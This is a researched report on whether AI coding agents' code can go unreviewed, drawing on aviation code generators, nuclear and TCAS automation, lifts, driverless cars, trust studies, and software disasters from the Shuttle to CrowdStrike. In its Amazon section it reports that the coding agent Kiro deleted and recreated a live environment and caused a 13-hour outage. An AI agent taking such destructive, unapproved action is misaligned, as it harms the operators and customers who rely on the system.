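Aviation teams still don't assume the compiler is correct. They rarely qualify it, and instead test the machine code on the processor that will run it. At Level A, engineers must also look for instructions the compiler added that correspond to nothing in the source, such as a test of whether a number is too large, and verify any they find. They can do this on a representative sample, so even at Level A nobody reads all the machine code. Ansys sells a set of sample C programs for this check, containing the kinds of code that KCG generates.

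This history therefore only partly supports Kleppmann's prediction that programmers will ignore agents' code as they now ignore machine code. Most programmers did stop reading compiler output, but for the most dangerous software, people still examine some of it.

### How coding agents compare

KCG's exemption from code review depends on repeatable output, a precise input language, a fixed version of the tool, costly qualification, and human review of the model from which it generates code. Coding agents could meet some of these conditions now, but not all.

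Given the same model and settings, KCG produces the same code every time. DO-178B, the previous version of the aviation standard, allowed teams to qualify only tools that did this. A coding agent given the same instruction twice will often write two different programs, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Switching off the randomness may not make the output identical. In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request to a language model 1,000 times with the randomness off. They got 80 different answers because the computer's rounding errors varied with the number of requests it was handling at once. After they rewrote part of the software that ran the model, all 1,000 answers were identical.

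Companies could therefore make agents repeatable, but this would help less than it does for KCG. If KCG translates a counting block correctly in tests, engineers have good reason to expect it to translate other counting blocks correctly, because the same rules apply to them all. An agent has no such rules, so it might implement "wait for three bad readings" correctly every time and still get a slightly different wording wrong.

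Ordinary language is also less precise than a SCADE model. "Wait for three bad readings" leaves open whether the count starts again after a good one. A team could give the agent a formal specification instead, which would settle this as long as someone had thought to cover that case.

A company can keep one version of an agent by running it on its own computers and never updating it. If the company rents a model over the internet instead, the supplier may withdraw it after a year or two, while aircraft stay in service for decades. Ellen Minderman, operations vice president of FGM, gave Wilson the same warning about code generators in 2002, saying that in ten years "you better be sure you still have that software generator".

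Qualification is the hardest condition to meet, and no coding agent is known to have reached TQL-1. The large AI companies could easily afford $5 million, but a developer must also define what the tool should do with each kind of input and show that tests exercise all of the code that does it. An agent's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can identify which ones implement a particular requirement.

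Any team could meet the condition that humans review the input, since this depends on the team and not on the agent. Such review matters even when the tool works perfectly. Wilson reports an experiment at the US National Security Agency in which one team wrote a program by hand and another generated it from a specification. The generated program had half as many errors, but one sentence in the specification was ambiguous, and the misreading spread throughout the generated code. The account comes from the head of an institute that researches such methods.

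Teams could also use agents without qualifying them. An agent could draw the SCADE model, engineers could review it, and KCG could generate the C code. The engineers would read the agent's work in a form designed for review, and, as today, nobody would read the C code.

Alternatively, a separate tool could check each program that an agent writes. Taft and colleagues explain that a tool for comparing generated code with its model needs only TQL-4, because it cannot insert a fault. Denney and Fischer, in *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, similarly argue for collecting evidence about the generated code, because they consider it infeasible to verify a realistic generator as strictly as its output. A small proof checker might do this for agents, but the team would still have to show that the specification was right.

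### What the ban on edits protects

Companies adopted code generators partly because people make mistakes. Ansys argues that programmers misread specifications and introduce errors when they turn them into code. But this doesn't explain the ban on editing generated code, because aviation software still includes code written by hand. Engineers write many of the low-level programs that connect KCG's code to the hardware, and DO-178C allows this hand-written code at level A after the usual reviews and tests. People also draw the models from which KCG generates code.

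Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also tell engineers to avoid automatic patches, in which a script alters the generated code. Scripting avoids mistakes caused by fatigue or a misread requirement, but it breaks the link between the model and the code just as manual editing does.

This precedent therefore supports the concern about lost evidence, but not the prediction that people will distrust a change because a human made it. Changing the 1 to a 3 in KCG's output would void the exemption whether an agent or an engineer did it, and either could make the change in the model without voiding the exemption.

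## Whether the public has come to trust machines over people before

Certified code generators show why engineers forbid hand edits, but few people outside the industry have ever had an opinion about them. The forecast of distrust is that society as a whole, not just engineers, will prefer machines to people. In nuclear power, aviation and lifts, machines already make decisions that people used to make, and driverless cars may follow.

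### The 30-minute rule in nuclear power

When a cooling pipe bursts in a nuclear reactor, automatic systems shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling. In many countries, designers must show that these systems can keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without relying on anyone in the control room to do the right thing.

According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, operators are most likely to make a mistake just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand what has happened. The risk falls as they get time to think. The 30-minute figure is a design rule and was not based on measurements of how long operators need. It requires companies to build automatic systems with enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to work for that long without operators.

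During the 30 minutes, operators can still start a safety system before it starts itself, or try to restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the plant's sensors still show that it is needed. ONR also accepts faster human action where the task is simple, such as a crane driver stopping the crane after hearing an alarm.

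The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed the danger of letting operators override automatic safety systems. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the flow within about five minutes. Part of the core melted. American companies had by then run commercial reactors for about two decades, and engineers had already begun drafting rules on operators' response times, so the accident was not their only evidence. It was engineers and regulators who changed their minds, and most people living near a reactor have probably never heard of the rules.

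### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

Airliners carry a device called TCAS that warns of collisions. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each one will come closest. At cruising altitude, it alerts the crew when a dangerous approach is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", usually an instruction to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft carry the device, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

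The United States required TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, on larger airliners from the end of 1993. Air traffic controllers could not see its advisories on their screens, so a controller might unknowingly tell a pilot to do the opposite. Under training guidance from 1997, pilots were to follow the device in such a conflict. ICAO (2002), the United Nations' aviation agency, later quoted that guidance to governments. ICAO's operating procedures were less clear and left the choice to the captain.

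On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two desks and noticed the danger late. With 43 seconds left, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a command to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the cargo crew received a command to descend. The Russian copilot twice pointed out the command to climb, but the captain followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

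Officials disagreed afterwards about what the rules had been. A manager at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that Russia would have received the 1997 guidance, DW reported. An official at the Russian transport ministry replied that European training rules set no priority and that the decision was the captain's.

A similar conflict had already caused a near miss over Japan in January 2001, which injured passengers and crew. In response to the two events, ICAO wrote to governments in August 2002 and then rewrote its procedures, according to its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) reports that since November 2003 pilots have had to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the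 aircraft, and a warning that they are about to hit the ground takes precedence. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms that pilots must still obey.

Regulators took about ten years from the first American requirement to settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or a controller when the two conflict. They acted on two specific events and on records of TCAS preventing collisions. ICAO reasoned that a controller may not know about an advisory, and that the other aircraft's crew may be flying the matching manoeuvre. Regulators did not conclude that controllers are worse than machines in general, and controllers still direct ordinary traffic.

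Pilots have changed more slowly than the rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar records to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *What's going on up there?*, a shorter account by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed only 38% correctly. In 58%, they responded too weakly or moved in the opposite direction.

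The 38% figure is probably too harsh. The standard assumption gives a pilot five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, so even a good response could fail a check at eight seconds. At 12 seconds the results were much better, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. The radar data could not show why. A binding rule, a fatal accident and nearly two decades of training had not made pilots reliably follow the machine's advisories.

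### How passengers accepted automatic lifts

Lifts are the best example of the public changing its mind. Push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves appeared in private houses and small blocks of flats from the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Larger buildings kept their operators. A historian told New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) that many people who entered a lift without an operator walked straight out and went to look for the operator.

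By the mid-1920s, automatic lifts could collect several passengers on one trip and stop level with each floor. In the second part of the *Elevator World* history, Gray quotes a 1926 advertisement in which the lift maker Otis called its push-button system "Safer and surer than human hands and heads." Building owners also had a financial reason to buy, since running two lifts day and night took four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year.

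New Yorkers learned how much they depended on elevator operators in 1945, when a strike halted the city and lost it $100 million in taxes. The first new office building with self-service elevators opened in Dallas in about 1950 (Southeastern Architectural Archive, 2011). Many passengers still struggled without an operator, so manufacturers began adding recorded voices to guide them in 1954, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*.

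A union leader estimated in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) that New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963. Some young women still would not board an empty lift and waited until about half a dozen people were inside, which suggests that they feared being alone with a stranger more than they feared the machinery. Operators had provided company and some protection as well as driving the lift.

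The public thus took around 60 years to accept automatic lifts. Owners moved first, mainly to save wages, and the public followed as the lifts became familiar and easier to use. Accident statistics seem to have played little part. Lift operators are also an unusual case, because theirs is the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that automation has eliminated, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). Operators lost their jobs because they were expensive and no longer necessary, and passengers still have no reason to avoid a lift that has one.

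### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has much better safety figures than the lift makers ever advertised. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

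This is strong evidence about injuries, although it comes from the company itself. It is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have been involved in about three over the same distance, too few for a firm comparison. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, estimated that a firm comparison could require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

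Public trust in self-driving vehicles lags far behind their safety record. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that 61% were afraid to ride in one. Waymo has driven most of its miles since then, so trust may have grown. But if people judged by crash figures alone, most would already prefer self-driving vehicles to human drivers.

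Human driving also remains legal, and regulators treat the machine as the one that needs permission. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, though no state would ban human drivers because several had done the same. Schneier, a security researcher, observes that people treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a human driver, and expects this to change with experience.

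Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* cites lifts as a precedent for its cars. The comparison suits the company but may be right. Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public only in 2020, and passengers took much longer than six years to trust automatic lifts.

### Experiments on trust in algorithms

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer advice from a person or from a computer, and their results seem to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In most of them, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off they were. Others saw a person's predictions, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether a person's predictions or the model's would determine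 their bonus.

Human forecasts of the students' success had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made similar mistakes. If this happens with coding agents, one widely reported failure could lead buyers to return to human engineers, even if agents were still safer on average.

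Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

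weight of advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would have moved to 159 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 156 if it came from other people.

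The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The preference also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. In a later experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. Engineers who review critical code are more like those professionals than like people guessing weights for a small payment.

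Later work mostly confirms that the preference depends on the task. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, had about 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs. Participants relied more on an algorithm than on other people's estimates, especially when the crowd was hard to count. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and when the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

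This last finding gives the forecast of distrust some support. Buyers don't need personal treatment from a brake controller, so many may well prefer agents' code if agents come to seem clearly more capable than engineers. But people can prefer one source without distrusting the other. Participants in Logg's experiment still moved almost a third of the way towards advice from other people.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A ban on editing agents' code by hand might therefore make some engineers trust the agents less.

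### Surveys about AI-written code

Developers use AI coding tools much more than they trust them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 people in 2025 and found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output and 46% distrusted it. Distrust had risen from 31% a year earlier. In the same year, Google's DORA research group found that 30% of the technology workers it surveyed had little or no trust in AI-generated code.

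In January 2026 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. Ninety-six percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar profits from such worries, and all three surveys predate the strongest agents of late 2026. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that programmers can stop checking agents' code without having come to trust it.

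Surveys of the public usually cover AI in general. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Most people have probably never considered who wrote the software in their car, so a survey on that question might measure little more than their feelings about AI.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the question, in which 1,026 engineers saw the same piece of code. Those who believed a colleague had used AI to write it rated the colleague's competence 9% lower than those who believed the colleague had written it unaided. The engineers were judging a person, not deciding whether to release the code, but they were biased against the use of AI, which is the opposite of what the forecast of distrust requires.

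### Operating a machine and writing its code

Reactor operators, controllers and lift attendants all lost authority over a machine while it was running. Engineers, not these workers, had written its software and designed its circuits. Regulators who told pilots to obey TCAS were telling them to trust work that other people had done years earlier, with time to test it. These precedents show authority moving from people under pressure to people who had planned ahead, at least as much as from people to machines.

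The same is true of driverless cars. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, argues that automation doesn't remove human error but moves it from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes can stay hidden in the code until the wrong conditions arise. This argument doesn't depend on her criticisms of driverless cars' safety record, which date from 2023. If agents write the code instead, they will be the source of the hidden errors.

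The other difference is how much time people have. The 30-minute rule assumes that people make fewer mistakes once they have had time to understand the situation. An engineer who spends two weeks changing the anti-lock brake controller has had that time, and colleagues can test the change before any car receives it. The reasoning behind the rule would therefore be a reason to distrust a hurried repair to a live system, but not human edits in general.

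The Überlingen collision is a closer parallel. The controller's instruction to one crew to descend might have prevented it if TCAS had not been directing the other crew to descend too. An engineer who edits generated code without changing the model it came from creates a similar conflict with the generator. In both cases, the danger comes from a person and a machine acting on different information.

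Passengers are also unlikely to be the first to distrust human edits. People can see that a driverless taxi has no driver, but someone braking on ice cannot tell whether an engineer or an agent set a value in the brake controller, and will judge the car by its maker's reputation and by news of crashes. Only people with access to the development records (engineers, business customers, insurers and regulators) can treat human edits differently. The public might come to distrust them too if investigators traced a fatal crash to a hand edit and newspapers reported that as the cause.

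### What would show that distrust had begun

Distrust of people would mean that a human edit still counted against a product even after the product had passed every check required for an agent's change. A ban on hand edits, or a requirement to repeat the tests after one, would not be enough to show this, since both could be explained by concern that earlier test results no longer apply to the edited code.

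Researchers could look for this with Logg's method by giving several hundred safety assessors the same change to the brake controller, with the same test results and proof, and telling half that an engineer wrote it and half that an agent did. If the first group asked for more tests or rejected the change more often, the assessors would be reacting to the author rather than the evidence. Outside the laboratory, the equivalent would be a contract or insurance policy that charged extra for fully checked human edits, or a regulator that required additional evidence only for those edits.

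## What happened when independent checks were kept, weakened or removed

Accidents and near misses are better evidence of whether trust is deserved than surveys and experiments, which show only whom people trust. Some makers of critical software kept independent checks for decades while others weakened or removed them, and investigators have often recorded what followed.

### The Space Shuttle

The flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, is probably the best case for intensive human inspection. The main program, written by IBM, had about 420,000 lines, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). About 275 people maintained it and the 1.4 million lines of software used to build and test it. Four computers on board ran identical copies and compared their results every few milliseconds. A fifth ran a smaller backup program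 written by a different company, Rockwell.

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that NASA and the programmers first agreed in writing on exactly what each change must do. One navigation upgrade of 6,366 lines had a 2,500-page specification. The programmers inspected the code in moderated meetings, much as Fagan had recommended. A separate group of verifiers, who reported to a different boss, then tried to find faults in the code. Whenever anyone found an error, the team worked out how it had got past each earlier check and searched the rest of the program for similar ones.

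By 1996 the team was finding 85% of its errors before formal testing and 99.9% before it delivered the software to NASA. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reported detection rates of about 80% before IBM assembled each new version and 98% before release. Both sets of figures combine inspection with other early checks, so they don't show how many errors inspection alone caught.

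*Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, a column that praises the Shuttle team and its code reviews, rejects Fishman's description of the software as "bug-free". Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, reports that the main program still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when Challenger was lost in 1986, though the loss was unrelated to software. Orr, who helped verify the program before its first flight, also counts 17 errors released from 1981 onwards that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. None took effect in flight. Engineers found seven of the 17 by analysing the software without running it and the other ten by running it.

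In September 1981, a crew in a simulator was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. Two simulated engine failures about a second apart had restarted a piece of code before it finished, which sent the program to an arbitrary instruction. All four computers failed together because they ran identical copies of the program. The crew switched to Rockwell's program, which worked.

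IBM then searched the main program for other code that an interruption could disrupt. It missed a similar fault in the code for the steering jets' fuel supply, apparently because confusing requirements led the searchers to think the fault could not occur. The software flew on two dozen missions with this fault before IBM found it in 1986, while preparing the software for new computers.

In 1988 another company, the NASA subcontractor McDonnell Douglas, audited the code and found a fault that had flown just as often. A count of the available engines started at 0 instead of 3. If an engine had failed within 40 milliseconds of the boosters igniting, the program would not have adjusted the power of the other two. Tests would rarely hit such a short interval, but someone reading the code can spot a wrong starting value without reproducing the failure.

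Inspection could also miss a mistake in a change as small as the one to the brake controller. In 1982 programmers replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could set for each mission. The value supplied was 1.61, the same limit in feet per second squared, but the program treated it as 1.61 g. The team had inspected this change but released it without testing. A crew training in the simulator exposed the error before the software flew.

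The National Research Council found that inspectors on the Shuttle project mostly compared the code with its requirements and rarely asked whether the requirements were right. In 1992 the main program failed to complete a calculation that Endeavour needed to reach a stranded satellite, because it mixed numbers stored at different precisions. The code matched its requirements and had passed every test before the flight.

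An outside contractor, Intermetrics, had earlier found more than 3,400 places where the program mixed precision in this way. To save money, the Shuttle program office limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which excluded the rendezvous calculation. The council's committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been free to continue.

### The Therac-25

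Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that AECL had left out some of the safeguards used in its previous model, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented it from operating in a dangerous state. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

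One programmer wrote the software for AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine over several years, reusing parts of an older machine's software and leaving little documentation. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of AECL's quality control, so it is unclear how much of the code anyone else read. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the calculation. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

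Several parts of the program shared memory without proper coordination, so one part could change a setting after another had checked it but before the machine acted on it. Such faults appear only when events happen in a particular order, which makes them hard to find by testing. A second programmer who knew about this danger might have spotted it in the code, though a hurried reviewer probably would not have.

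The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that led to two Therac-25 overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks prevented any injuries, and nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. This is close to a natural experiment, because the error killed people only on the machine that lacked those interlocks.

AECL corrected individual faults in the Therac-25 as they emerged, but this did not make the machine safe. In 1987 it recalled the Therac-25 to make changes that included adding hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner quote a physicist who proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of machine before hospitals use it. Such a panel could have objected to the missing interlocks without reading any code.

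AECL and hospital staff also trusted the machine over its patients. When the first victim said it had burned her, the technician said that was impossible. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no similar incidents had occurred, although the first victim had sued the company four months earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Coding errors like the Therac-25's are an unusual cause of accidents. Leveson and Turner observe that most accidents involving computers come from wrong or incomplete requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, fit this pattern.

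Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The program did what its specification required, so a reviewer who checked the code against the specification would have approved it.

A reviewer who questioned the specification could have asked why a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing also made unsafe assumptions about how pilots who did not know about MCAS would respond, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). AirInsight (2020) reports that people at Boeing raised concerns about MCAS, but that the company dismissed the concerns or dealt with them inadequately.

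The FAA should have provided an independent check, but under a program mandated by Congress it delegated part of the certification work to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Good Morning America reported that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional investigation, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". Closer reading of the MCAS code would have done little to prevent the crashes. Some people had already seen problems with the aircraft but lacked the authority to stop it. Warden's proposed safety veto is meant to correct that weakness.

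### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company frequently sends updates that describe new things to look for. The Hacker News (2024) reported that one of these updates crashed millions of Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Airlines and hospitals were among the customers affected.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the update contained rules for comparing 21 values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. An automatic validator checked the update on the assumption that the software would supply 21, and passed it. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed. The specification of the "lookup" function described earlier rules out this kind of fault.

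The mismatch had been present for months. In testing and earlier updates, the rule for the 21st value had accepted anything, so the software never had to read that value. In a statement quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*, the company said the error "evaded multiple layers of build validation and testing".

A person who read only the July update would probably have approved it too, because it matched the published format. Someone who compared the format with the code could have noticed that the format had 21 fields but the code supplied only 20 values. A simple program could have made the same comparison, and a test that used a specific value in the last field could have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's main remedies were automatic. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports that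 the company added a check on the number of fields and began releasing updates in stages, so that a fault would show up before it reached everyone.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, sometimes wrongly showed money missing from a branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on its records to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) recounts.

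English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", and Parliament repealed it. After the repeal, a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence of a fault in a system that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could examine.

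Thimbleby argues in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up trials by helping courts avoid a technical examination of the software. Such an examination might have saved many of the subpostmasters. If an independent expert had been able to study Horizon's code and known faults, as Barr studied Toyota's code, the first defendants could have challenged Horizon's records properly.

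In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and proposed that any reform should cover only evidence generated by software, including AI (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). The presumption was still in place on 10 March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" in the House of Lords and pressed the government to pursue the matter through the rules of court procedure (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

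Horizon is a warning about where distrust of human edits could lead. Suppose an engineer and a coding agent both change a brake controller, the brakes fail, and the manufacturer assumes the agent's work was correct. The engineer would have to prove that the fault was in the agent's code, which the engineer, if dismissed, might no longer be allowed to see.

### Amazon's outages in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let its coding agent Kiro make changes that led to an outage. Kiro deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in, and the outage lasted 13 hours, according to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026). Amazon blamed the engineers and said the outage's effects were very limited. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that one of two outages that month affected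 a single service in parts of mainland China, and that customers would not have noticed the other.

AWS responded with new safeguards, including mandatory peer review, according to *Amazon's AI coding tool botched infrastructure changes, triggering major outage* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. A second engineer would probably have stopped Kiro from deleting a live environment. But that engineer would have been approving an action, as with Yubico's physical key, and might not have needed to read any code.

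In March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed for nearly six hours after a faulty software release. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also reports.

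Amazon disputes much of this. A spokesperson denied the reported change to code review, according to Tech Brew. The company also says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems failed to contain. Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

The evidence for the sign-off rule is therefore a leaked note, which many outlets repeated and Amazon has not confirmed. If the note is accurate, a company that strongly promotes coding agents decided it needed more human review, at least for a time. It is unclear what was wrong with the code behind the March outage, so nobody outside Amazon can judge whether a senior engineer would have caught the problem. Agents were not to blame for the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which PC Gamer attributes to an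 error in the system that translates internet names into addresses.

### Human reading or independence

Several of these checks failed because they relied on the same assumption as the work they were meant to test. AECL's analysts assumed that the software would work, and CrowdStrike's validator was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, as the format specified. The checks that succeeded did not share the assumptions of the work they were checking. Mechanical interlocks protected patients from the Therac-20's software, Rockwell's program kept working when IBM's froze, and McDonnell Douglas read code that another company had written. Only the last check involved a person reading code, so these cases are stronger evidence for independent checks than for human code review.

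These cases don't show that critical software would be safe without human readers, though. Engineers found seven of the Shuttle's 17 most dangerous released errors without running the program. Agents might now find such errors as well as people do, but none of these cases tests that, because the older cases all involved software that people wrote and checked. In the 737 MAX and satellite rendezvous cases, someone also needed to question a requirement, and an agent that checks code only against its specification would have approved the code in both.

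An independent checker also needs enough power to act on what it finds. NASA cut short Intermetrics' analysis, FAA managers overruled their experts, and the subpostmasters had no access to Horizon's code. A company that configures its own reviewing agents and can switch them off when they delay a release would have more control over them than NASA had over Intermetrics.

These cases are not a representative sample, because investigators study disasters, while a reviewer who prevents one usually leaves only a pull request comment as a record. Shuttle engineers did record the errors they caught, but the project also had an unusually large budget and a stable, experienced team, so its success cannot be credited to inspection alone.

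### An incident record that could settle the question

The Shuttle team's error database is a good model for the missing record on coding agents. For every error over almost 20 years, it listed who found the error, what they were doing at the time, how the error had entered the program, and why each earlier check had missed it. A record for coding agents would also need to state who or what wrote and reviewed each change, and whether a person read the change or approved it without reading it.

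The record would have to include changes that caused no trouble, because otherwise nobody could calculate how often each kind of change fails. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 aerospace software incidents from 1962 to 2023. Such a collection shows how software tends to fail, but not whether human review makes failure less likely. An outside body should keep the record, since a company may prefer to blame a user for an agent's mistake, or the reverse.

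Even a complete record could make human reviewers look ineffective, because companies are likely to give them the riskiest changes. A fairer test would run the same automatic checks on every change, have a person also review a randomly chosen half, and count the serious faults that emerged later in each group.

Such a test would need many code changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 still has a serious fault after the automatic checks, and human review would halve this rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would expect about 47 faults without human review and 24 with it. Google could run this test, since Sadowski and colleagues had nine million changes to study there. Companies that make brake controllers or flight software change far less code, so they would probably have to pool their records.

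## How many faults agents make and how many human reviewers catch

Until someone keeps such a record, the best evidence comes from smaller comparisons of agents and people at writing and reviewing code. Whether agents write fewer faults than people depends on the agent and on how researchers count faults. The results for reviewing are clearer. In a large test on real projects, the best agent found most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, though it missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

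### Faults by author

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, published in December 2025, is the source of the often-quoted figure that AI-written changes contain about 1.7 times as many problems as human-written ones. CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects, 150 written by people alone and 320 written with an AI's help. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.83 problems each and the others 6.45, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

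CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this result, and its count includes maintainability problems as well as bugs. It counts problems per pull request, so larger pull requests could explain part of the gap. Loker, who presented the results for CodeRabbit, admitted that it was difficult to confirm who had written what.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how often developers later undid a change, which is a closer measure of real failures. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

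| Author | Merged changes followed by a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

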